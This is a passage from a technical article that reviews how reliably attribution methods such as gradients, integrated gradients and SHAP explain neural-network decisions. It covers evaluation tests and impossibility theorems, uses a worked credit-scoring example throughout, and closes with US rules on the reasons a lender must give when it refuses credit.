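Hooker and colleagues found that removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. They did not test input-times-gradient. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that, on smaller photographs, accuracy did not fall until the 70% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports that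 integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR despite satisfying axioms such as completeness.

Part of the poor result comes from how signs were treated. The rankings in the table put large positive scores at the top and large negative scores at the bottom, so the test kept pixels with a strong negative effect on the output. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, so that only size counted, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a related method did slightly better than random, which is still weak for methods with access to the whole network.

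Hooker and colleagues could not explain why squared SmoothGrad did so much better than the rest, and squaring alone doesn't explain it. They noticed that squared SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the simpler methods removed scattered pixels.

### What ROAR measures besides faithfulness

Scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in because each one usually resembles its neighbours. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of the pixels in bird photographs. A retrained network reached 62.0% accuracy when they removed pixels at random, but only 5.3% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. The rectangle would score as an excellent explanation under ROAR, even though neither choice of pixels uses any information about the network.

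Researchers blurred the attribution maps from several methods, including input-times-gradient, before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a variant of the test designed to reduce such distortions.

Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution map can score better under ROAR while losing all its information about the model. In a simple example, images have two independent pixels, and the correct label depends only on pixel 1. The original attribution ranks pixel 1 first for one model and pixel 2 first for another, so the ranking identifies the model. A rule that always ranks pixel 1 first gives no information about either model, but it scores better because ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines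 the label.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* found the same thing in practice. Two methods that make smooth maps slightly outperformed the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared when that method's maps were smoothed too. The strong results for squared SmoothGrad may therefore be partly due to the shape of the regions it removes.

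Retraining also replaces the model the attribution was meant to explain. Suppose a lender's data include both the share of credit used and the share unused, and the current model relies only on the share used. A model retrained without that column can use the other and be just as accurate. Under ROAR, the share used would then appear unimportant, although the current model depends on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is removed. They recommend removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would show that a group of features was redundant but not which of them the original model used.

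### Comparing the top features with the bottom ones

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind saliency maps directly: pixels with larger gradients should matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. Their test, DiffROAR, trains one new network on images that keep only the top k% of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom k%:

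DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, so the problem with signs doesn't arise.

The results depended on the network and the data. For small networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the gradients passed the test. On pictures of clothing, they did no better than random rankings for most values of k. For larger networks trained on two sets of everyday photographs, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the gradients were worse than random rankings at picking out the most informative pixels. Gradients from networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs did much better. Their results were positive on all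 four datasets and improved as the researchers trained against larger changes.

DiffROAR still relies on retraining, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has a top half and a bottom half. One half, chosen at random, contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square pattern that is the same for both labels.

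Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. But the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients of ordinary networks also became accurate. They conclude that an ordinary network's gradient for one image "leaks" information about where the digit appears in other images.

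A proof shows that this can happen in a simplified case. In one version, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and the other nine are zero. An ordinary network learns to classify every case correctly, but its gradient is equally large at all five positions where the label could appear.

The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because putting a 1 in any of those five positions would change the output. It fails only as an explanation of what produced this output. *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* (Yasin, Hare and Marcu, 2024) also reports experiments in which gradients did not necessarily find the features that mattered to a prediction.

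In the ten-number example, multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem, because the four unused positions contain zeros. Similarly, if a credit model counts defaults in each of the past five years, the slope might be the same for every year, but input-times-gradient would give a nonzero score only to years with a default. Multiplication is less certain to help in BlockMNIST, because the irrelevant half of the image contains a pattern, not just zeros.

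### Randomising the model

More basically, an attribution should depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. If the attribution map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it can't help anyone understand or debug the network.

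The plain gradient and Grad-CAM's heat maps changed, as they should. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps throughout.

Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients had mixed results. For one photograph of a bird, their maps still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But when they ranked pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

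A second test used training data with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. A large enough network can memorise such labels, but it learns no real connection between the images and the digits. Many of the signs in the input-times-gradient maps changed, but the digit was still clearly visible, so an analyst could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

To find out why, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same photograph by different sets of random numbers in place of gradients. The products still resembled each other, because the photograph dominated them. The same thing happens if we give the credit model random weights:

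| | Applicant's value | Random weight, first draw | Product | Random weight, second draw | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | +0.7 | +42 | −0.8 | −48 |
| Amount requested | 20 | −0.5 | −10 | +0.6 | +12 |
| Card utilisation | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.81 | −0.4 | −0.36 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 4 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +0.5 | +2.0 |

The two sets of weights have nothing in common, and every product changes sign. Yet both sets rank the features by size as income, amount, inquiries and utilisation, which is the order of the applicant's values. A lender that listed the "most important factors" by size alone could get much the same list from a meaningless model. Signs matter more to an applicant, since only a feature that lowered the score can be a reason for refusal.

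### Objections to the randomisation test

Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that used the model's weights only to generate random scores would pass, because changing the weights would change the scores. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present the test as a way to rule methods out for certain tasks.

Gupta and Arora (2019) help existing methods pass with a simple addition that leaves the underlying calculation unchanged. They compute a map for every possible label and make the labels compete for each pixel.

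Failing may not prove much either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. If a photograph contains only one object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, since there is little else to highlight. The paper instead used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had learned to identify and differed from a random network's maps. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed this version, so the paper concludes that such tests give no reason to prefer one over the other.

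*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to random weights, which counts as a pass. But it suggests that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change because the new gradients are noisy, even if the old map explained the trained network poorly.

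### Disconnecting parts of the input

Another approach is to build a network in which some inputs can't affect the output, so that any score they receive must be wrong. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four photographs in a grid and passed each one separately through the network, with its own final classifier. In this setting, which they call DiFull, the photograph in the top left can't influence the classification of the one in the bottom right. They generated 2,000 attributions for each method and measured how much of the positive score fell on the correct photograph.

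The plain gradient, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all scored nearly perfectly. This follows from how they are calculated, because a pixel disconnected from the output has a gradient of zero. Grad-CAM did worse. When two photographs in the grid showed the same kind of object, it highlighted both, although only one was connected to the output it was explaining.

Rao and colleagues also ran an ordinary version of the test, in which the network processes the whole grid at once. For maps of the original pixels, positive scores from the gradient-based methods were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. This result is harder to interpret because the network may have used the other photographs. For example, its score for one breed of dog might also respond to another breed in the opposite corner.

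Blurring the maps helped here too. With a wide enough blur, integrated gradients on the original pixels outperformed Grad-CAM in one type of network. Blurring also helped input-times-gradient in the same network, but not after Rao and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common step that recentres the values inside a network. They think recentring scrambles the signs of the individual contributions, so positive and negative scores no longer separate into clear regions.

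Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't test whether the scores within the correct photograph are accurate. A similar test couldn't show a lender whether a method correctly attributes a decision among the columns the lender's model uses.

### A benchmark for tables

Katakam's May 2026 benchmark, the source of the linear-rule results given earlier, does test how methods divide the scores, and it uses tables instead of images. Besides the linear rule, it includes a rule that adds curves such as sines and squares and another that relies mainly on products of features. For each rule, Katakam compared a trained network's attributions with scores derived from the rule.

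Besides four established methods, the benchmark includes Katakam's own, AGOP-IxG, which filters each gradient before multiplying it by the feature's distance from the average. The filter comes from the gradients g of all n training cases:

M = (1/n) × Σ g gᵀ

This matrix, the average gradient outer product, records the combinations of features that the model is often sensitive to. AGOP-IxG keeps the strongest combinations and multiplies the gradient for the current case by the resulting matrix. This amplifies the parts of the gradient that are common across the training data and removes those that are rare or weak.

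| Method | Share of score on irrelevant features, linear rule | Same, rule with curves | Same, rule with products | Rank correlation with the known answer, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 | 0.71 |
| SHAP | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 | 0.56 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.52 |

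Lower shares and higher correlations are better. Input-times-gradient did worst on the linear rule, where its five highest-ranked features included only about three of the five that mattered. On the other two rules, it scored almost the same as integrated gradients. LIME, which fits a linear model around each case, did well on the linear rule but badly on the nonlinear ones.

As with the linear rule, the known answer describes the data, not the network. Katakam therefore excludes cases that the network misclassified, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. The labels contained random errors, and Katakam reports that the network still fitted its training data perfectly, so it must have learned more than the rule. It may have used the irrelevant features to memorise the errors.

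This affects AGOP-IxG in particular. Its filter removes slopes that are unusual in the training data, which brings its attributions closer to the underlying rule. But if an unusual slope in the network changed an applicant's score, removing it makes the explanation less faithful. The benchmark can't distinguish these two effects. It also ignores signs, so a method could show that a feature helped an applicant when it hurt them, and its benchmark score wouldn't drop.

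Katakam then applied ROAR to real data, including records of 30,000 credit-card customers, some of whom had defaulted. The five methods were nearly tied. The retrained networks' accuracy, averaged over the removal of up to half the features, ranged from about 74.9% for LIME's ranking to 76.7% for input-times-gradient's (lower is better). On census data about income, the methods were even closer, and input-times-gradient came second.

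The tie on the card data is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. About 78% of these customers did not default, so always predicting repayment would be about as accurate as the original network, which scored 77.4% and so had little accuracy to lose. Katakam also averaged the attributions over all customers to get one ranking per method. Swapping two customers' explanations would leave the average and the ROAR result unchanged, even though both customers would now have the wrong explanation. The test can therefore help someone choose features for a model, but it can't check the reasons given to one person.

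### Using the model's own weights as the answer

OpenXAI, a public benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the gap between the rule and the model. One of its faithfulness measures compares attributions with the weights of a logistic regression model, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, so what the model computes is known.

But using the weights as the correct answer assumes that an attribution should measure sensitivity. In the credit model, the plain gradient would get a perfect score for giving everyone the same explanation. An attribution that correctly assigned more importance to inquiries for someone with low utilisation and ten inquiries would score lower.

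### Where the results agree

Rankings of the methods change from test to test, an inconsistency also found in work by Tomsett and others that Boggust and colleagues cite. In the results above, the plain gradient passes the randomisation test and is nearly perfect on DiFull, but does worse than chance in some of the retraining tests. Guided Backprop fails the original randomisation test, yet a version that averages squared scores over noisy copies had one of the best ROAR results on bird photographs, with accuracy falling to 5.2%.

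Across these tests, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients usually behave alike. Both keep the outline of the input when the network's weights are random, both assign no attribution to disconnected pixels, and their scores on Katakam's nonlinear rules differ by about 0.01. Integrated gradients has a clear advantage only on the linear rule. Its better theoretical properties might suggest a larger advantage, but few of these tests involve the saturation it was designed to handle.

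The network often affects the score as much as the method does. Adversarial training turned DiffROAR results from negative to positive, and batch normalisation determined whether blurring helped input-times-gradient. A lender therefore can't assume that a method that did well on a published benchmark will do well on its own model. It would have to rerun the tests on that model, with a reference point that suits its decisions.

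Even then, most of the results would be averages over many cases. An analyst can check the claimed contributions to a single refusal by changing the features and rerunning the model, as in the deletion test on the refused applicant.

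## Which questions can no attribution of this kind answer?

Changing the features and rerunning the credit model also shows what would have got the loan approved. The refused applicant scores −1.5 and needs 0, so a single change has to add 1.5 points. Dividing 1.5 by a feature's weight gives the size of the change:

| | Applicant's value | Value that brings the score to 0 | Contribution measured from the average applicant |
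|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Amount requested ($ thousands) | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Income ($ thousands) | 60 | 135 | 0 |

Each row gives a counterfactual, which is what the model would have decided if a feature had been different. Any one of the four changes would reverse the refusal, even though two of the features contributed nothing. Asking for less money is probably the easiest change, since the applicant could do it the same day, but a list of the features that lowered the score would not include the amount requested.

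Both columns of results are correct. A contribution is the weight times the distance from the average, while the change needed is 1.5 divided by the weight. Someone who knows the model is linear can recover the weight for utilisation from its contribution, because −1.8 divided by a distance of 0.6 is −3. The amount is at its average, so the same calculation gives 0 divided by 0, and a contribution of 0 there is compatible with any weight.

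Contributions to the score also don't depend on the pass mark. If the lender raised the pass mark from 0 to 1, every contribution would stay the same, but the applicant would need 2.5 more points. Having no inquiries would add only 2, so no change in inquiries alone could lead to approval.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon et al., 2024) shows that attributions can highlight features that would not change the prediction if the person acted on them. Sometimes the person receiving the explanation has no available action that would change the prediction. The paper calls this problem "reasons without recourse", where recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing something.

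### Two models with the same attribution

In a linear model, an analyst can use the weights to work out which changes to the input would alter the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for more flexible models, a large class of attributions can leave the user no better able to identify those changes than by guessing.

Their setting is a user who sees an attribution and has to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether paying down the cards a little would raise this applicant's score. The user can apply any rule to the numbers, including one that involves chance. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule gives "yes" when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability that it gives "no" when the true answer is no. Both refer to the models on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "yes" gives 1 and 0. The total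 is 1 either way. For any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, the theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

provided that the range of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Linearity here is the axiom about sums of models, so the theorem is not restricted to linear models. It covers integrated gradients and SHAP.

Two versions of the credit model show why it holds. Model A is the original, which subtracts 3 points per unit of utilisation. Model B is the same up to a utilisation of 0.3. Above that, its score falls twice as steeply until 0.7, by 6 points per unit, and then rises by 3 points per unit. With the applicant's other features unchanged, the scores are:

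| Card utilisation | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the applicant) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.7 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 (the average) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each model adds up one term per feature, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both give a feature the difference between its term at the applicant's value and its term at the baseline. With the average applicant as the baseline, utilisation gets −1.8 in both models, and the other features' attributions match too. But reducing utilisation from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the score by 0.6 in model A and lowers it by 0.6 in model B. Reducing it to 0.4 leads to approval in A and refusal in B.

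A user who sees identical attributions for A and B must answer "yes" with the same probability, p, in both cases. The true answer is yes for A and no for B, so sensitivity is at most p and specificity is at most 1 − p. Their sum therefore can't exceed 1.

The same construction works for other attributions. The term can behave in any way near the applicant, because its shape further away can be adjusted until the contribution equals the required number. The model class must be flexible enough to allow this, and the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the question is about. If the method compares the applicant with a whole population, the adjustment must give the term the right average over that population instead of the right value at one point.

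In a model that only adds up separate terms, a feature's contribution correctly predicts the effect of moving that feature to its baseline value. For example, resetting utilisation to its baseline of exactly 0.3 adds 1.8 points in both models, as the attribution implies. The contribution gives little information about the effect of moving the feature only halfway to the baseline, or past it.

A user who considered models A and B equally likely before seeing the attribution has no reason to change that view afterwards. It is reasonable to think that a lender is unlikely to use model B and that a worst case may be rare, but anyone who rules out B on those grounds is relying on other knowledge about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to recourse and to the search for spurious features, which a model uses although they have no real connection with the outcome.

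### What the gradient guarantees

The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not cover it. At a utilisation of 0.9, the slope is −3 in model A and +3 in model B. A user who sees the slope knows which way the score will move after a small enough change in utilisation.

Potyka and colleagues call an attribution locally faithful in the qualitative sense if, for every input, there is some distance within which raising a feature with a positive score raises the output and lowering it lowers the output, with the reverse for a negative score. They prove that the gradient meets this standard for every differentiable classifier, and that no method that meets it can give a feature the opposite sign to its slope.

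Their standard for the size of the scores is stricter. If the inputs change by amounts hᵢ, the scores should predict the new output:

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ hᵢ × scoreᵢ

The error must also shrink faster than the change as the change gets smaller. Only the gradient satisfies this requirement, which follows almost directly from the definition of a derivative.

The guarantee on signs does not cover scores of zero, so an attribution that gave every feature 0 would satisfy it, and the zero slope of a saturated feature does not violate it. The guarantee can also be limited to tiny changes in a feature. Potyka and colleagues use a classifier with one feature, whose output is 1 / (1 + e^(−x²)). At x = −0.5 the output is 0.56 and the slope is negative. Raising x to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, but raising it to 1 increases the output to 0.73. The closer a negative input is to 0, the shorter the distance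 over which its slope gives the right direction.

In model B, the slope is reliable down to a utilisation of 0.7. An applicant who took it as general advice would run up the cards to their limit, reach a score of −1.2 and still be refused. Lowering utilisation to 0.35 or less would instead lead to approval.

These results are compatible with those of Bilodeau and colleagues. Potyka and colleagues prove that, for a given model and input, the gradient is faithful within some distance of that input, but the distance can differ between models. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the range of changes first. They prove that, for any complete and linear method, some pair of models will behave differently over that range even though a user cannot reliably tell them apart from their attributions. Neither result implies that the gradient can predict how a model's output would change if someone paid off half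 a card balance.

A stronger guarantee applies to monotonic models, in which raising a feature either never lowers the output or never raises it. Potyka and colleagues prove that the sign of a non-zero slope then holds over the feature's whole range. The size of the slope can still change, because a monotonic score can rise steeply near the applicant's current value and flatten out before the pass mark.

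Another test used logistic regression models trained on data about diabetes, banknotes and breast tumours. It measured the correlation between each method's ranking of the features and the ranking by the model's weights, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The gradient scored 1 on all three datasets and LIME at least 0.976, but SHAP scored 0.17, −0.07 and 0.27. These scores are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear, because the test, like OpenXAI's, treats the weights as the correct answer. It therefore favours methods that measure how sensitive the output is to each feature over methods that measure how much each feature contributed to it.

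### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly. They find that this can outperform many more complex attribution methods. For the applicant's cards, this means running the model at several lower utilisations, as in the table above. A single run at 0.4 is enough to distinguish A from B.

The number of runs grows when several features can change at once, because there are many more combinations to try. Suppose that a share q of the permitted combinations would lead to approval, and the lender tries n of them at random. The chance of missing every successful one is

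(1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the combinations work, 60 trials will miss them all about 4.6% of the time. If only 0.1% work, the lender needs about 3,000 trials for the same chance of finding one. A search that uses earlier results to choose later trials may need fewer.

Someone still has to decide which changes to permit. Allowing age to decrease would produce useless remedies, and not allowing the loan amount to change would hide a useful one. The method also requires access to the model, which a lender has and an applicant usually doesn't. But each answer is exact for the change the lender tried, whatever the shape of the model.

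### One score for two kinds of importance

Srinivas and Fleuret argue in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that an attribution with only one score per feature cannot satisfy two natural ideas of importance at the same time.

On one view, a feature matters if changing it has a large effect on the output. In a model made of linear pieces, such as a ReLU network, these effects are the same everywhere within a piece, so the attribution scores should be the same for every input in that piece. This property is called weak dependence on the input.

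The other idea is completeness, which means that the scores should account for the output. The definition here is broader than usual, requiring only that some formula recover the output from the scores and the input, even if it isn't a simple sum.

Their argument is that four scores can't encode five independent numbers, barring tricks such as interleaving the digits of two numbers. The credit model has four weights and a constant. Under weak dependence, the four scores must be the same for every applicant, so a formula could recover everyone's output from them only if they encoded all four weights and the constant. The gradient, for instance, gives the right weights but omits the constant of 5, so it is the same for a model that scores everybody 2 points lower.

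Complete methods fail the other requirement. In one of their examples, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ while both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients from zero gives these scores:

| Input | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 3 and 1 |

The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points, but the scores rank x₂ above x₁ at the nearest point and below it at the furthest. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. But it is reasonable for someone who wants to know each input's contribution, because x₂ accounted for most of the change in the output early in the path and x₁ for most of it later.

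Srinivas and Fleuret score the model's constants as well as its features. The slopes and the constants' scores together satisfy both properties. In the credit model, this amounts to writing out the whole formula. A neural network can have a constant for every unit, so its list of scores would be very long, though for images they combine the scores into one map.

The extra scores can be hard to use as reasons. The saturated credit model, for example, stops counting utilisation above 0.6. For the refused applicant, the full-gradient method gives utilisation a slope of 0 and assigns the lost 1.8 points to a constant. The scores add up, but the applicant would not recognise that the constant is related to credit cards.

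### Replies based on simpler models

The most direct reply to these theorems is that they allow for very flexible models, and nobody can build model B if the rules require a linear score. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how much simplicity is enough to make explanations informative, for tabular data and several kinds of explanation.

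Günther and colleagues start with a user who knows what kind of model made a decision and what the model's output was. Many models fit that description. An explanation narrows the set to models that would have produced that explanation too. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples of other cases, the smaller set allows fewer patterns of predictions than the larger one. An explanation that merely repeated the output would be perfectly accurate but uninformative.

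| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness | Functions with limits on both steepness and how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees with a limit on depth |
| Any counterfactual | Continuous functions and trees of any depth | Trees with a limit on depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | | Continuous functions and trees of any depth |

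The proof for gradients resembles the construction of model B on a smaller scale. Given any finite sample of other applicants, someone can give the model any slope at the explained applicant by altering it only in a tiny area around that applicant, without changing the predictions for the sample. This works even if the model always stays close to a straight line. A thousand explanations don't help, because each one can be matched by altering the model in another tiny area.

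The nearest counterfactual is an exception because it describes a whole region. Every input closer than it must get the same decision as the original. Günther and colleagues point out that practical software searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

A limit on how fast the slope changes makes the gradient useful over a distance. Suppose the slope for utilisation is −3 at the applicant, and the lender can guarantee that it changes by at most β for each unit of utilisation. Reducing utilisation by h must then add at least

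3h − βh²/2

points, as long as h is no more than 3/β. If β is 10, the largest gain that this guarantees is 0.45 points, at a utilisation of 0.6, which is well short of the 1.5 points needed. If β is 2, a reduction to about 0.27 is certain to lead to approval. In the linear model β is 0, and the formula gives the exact answer of 0.4.

Restricted models are therefore an exception, but the user has to know the restriction. An ordinary ReLU network has no such restriction, since its slope jumps at every bend. Günther and colleagues show that evidence of a stable slope around the particular applicant would also be enough. In both cases, the lender has to supply information beyond the attribution.

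Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their standard for calling an explanation informative is low, so an explanation can meet it and still be of little practical use. The standard is demanding in another way, because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. Trained models are not arbitrary functions, and a user might reasonably judge some function shapes improbable, but they leave arguments from probability to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging and exploring data, where an occasional false lead does little harm.

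### When methods disagree

In practice, analysts encounter these limits when methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what signs.

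Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on several datasets, including German Credit, which has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. On COMPAS, across every model and measure of agreement they tried, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input-times-gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The German Credit results generally followed the same pattern, with more disagreement overall, possibly because there were more features to rank.

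We should expect this split if slopes and contributions are different quantities. It also appears in the linear credit model, where every calculation is exact. In magnitude, the gradient is largest for utilisation, followed by inquiries, the amount and income, while input-times-gradient is largest for the amount, followed by utilisation, inquiries and income. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.4.

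Two methods can give the same feature opposite signs without either being wrong. In model B, for example, utilisation has a slope of +3 and a contribution of −1.8, and both are correct. One data scientist, however, described two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against it, and would have trusted the prediction only with the explanation in which it counted towards the refusal.

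Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people from universities and companies which of two explanations they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the cases where it was offered, and input-times-gradient in 7.0%. They commonly cited a method's theory or how recent it was, or said that an explanation matched their intuition, and none of their three main reasons started from what the explanation was for. Only 14% of those who had encountered such disagreements in their own work mentioned measuring faithfulness.

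*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree. This could make analysts' work easier, but agreement is a doubtful goal when the methods measure different things. A lender that trained its model so that slopes and contributions ranked the features in the same order would be hiding a real difference between the two.

Explanations can also change when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study overall rankings of features across retrained copies of a model. If two features are closely correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, one copy may rely more on the first and another more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each copy must then change between copies, so it can't be stable unless it ranks the two features equally. They found unstable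 rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their theorem is separate from that of Bilodeau and colleagues. They wrongly describe that earlier theorem as showing that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, although integrated gradients does.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking of features much steadier. For a refused applicant, however, the average would describe all of those models, and at most one of them made the decision.

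## What must a lender tell an applicant it turns down?

US federal law requires lenders to describe the factors behind the decision they actually made, so a score averaged over 25 retrained models would be a poor basis for a refusal letter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out what the notice must contain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is in charge of the regulation, gives most of the detail about scoring systems in its official commentary.

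Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds, and added the duty to give reasons, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes the notices as a way to make credit decisions transparent. Having to give reasons also makes it harder for a lender to hide an unlawful one.

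### Which decisions require a notice

The Act calls these decisions adverse actions. They include refusing credit, revoking it, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms the applicant requested. They do not include refusing more credit to someone already in default or refusing to go above a credit limit set earlier.

Under the regulation, which the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* reproduces, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing. The notice has to identify the lender, include a standard paragraph about discrimination and name the federal agency that supervises the lender. It must also either give the reasons for the refusal or explain how to get them. If the lender chooses the second option, the applicant has 60 days to ask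 and the lender then has 30 days to answer, so an applicant who doesn't ask may never see the reasons.

The rules are lighter for some lenders and for some types of applicant. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give the whole notice orally. A business with more than $1 million in annual revenue gets written reasons only if it requests them in writing.

A lender can also make a counteroffer. If it offered the refused applicant $10,000 instead of $20,000, the applicant would learn about the easiest route to approval, which the rules on reasons do not require the lender to disclose. If the applicant doesn't accept, the lender must send a notice of adverse action within 90 days of making the offer, unless the offer included one.

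If an applicant leaves out information and the lender has too little data to decide, it can refuse the application as incomplete or ask for what is missing. But if it had enough data to decide, it can't give the missing information as the reason. For example, if an applicant leaves out the number of years in their current job and the lender's model automatically fills in the blank and scores the application, the lender has made a decision on the merits and must give the reasons for it.

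### What makes a reason specific

Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "specific". Under the regulation, though, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or policies, or just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter that read "your score was −1.5 and you needed 0" would be accurate, but it would break the rule because it names none of the factors that produced the score.

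The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives examples of the detail required. If a lender refuses an application because the credit report shows overdue debts, the letter must mention those debts. It isn't enough to disclose that the lender obtained and used a credit report. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy.

However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a letter can give the reason as "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The refused applicant's letter could therefore list "card utilisation" without adding that it was too high, that it was 0.9, or that 0.4 would have been low enough. Most people could guess that their utilisation was too high. "Number of credit accounts" is harder to interpret, because one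 model may penalise having too few accounts and another having too many.

The lender can therefore leave the sign of an attribution out of the letter, but it still has to get the sign right, because a factor that raised the score can't be a reason for refusal.

### How many reasons are principal

The regulation requires the lender to give the "principal" reason or reasons but doesn't define "principal". The commentary sets no number. It advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but it also forbids leaving out any principal reason. If five factors lowered a score by about the same amount, a lender could list all five despite the advice, but listing only four would risk omitting a principal reason.

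Even with an attribution, the lender has to decide which contributions count as principal reasons. The choice is obvious for the refused applicant, because only utilisation and inquiries lowered the score relative to the average. But a model with hundreds of inputs may produce dozens of small negative contributions with no clear gap between them, and the regulation doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to count as principal.

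### The factors actually used

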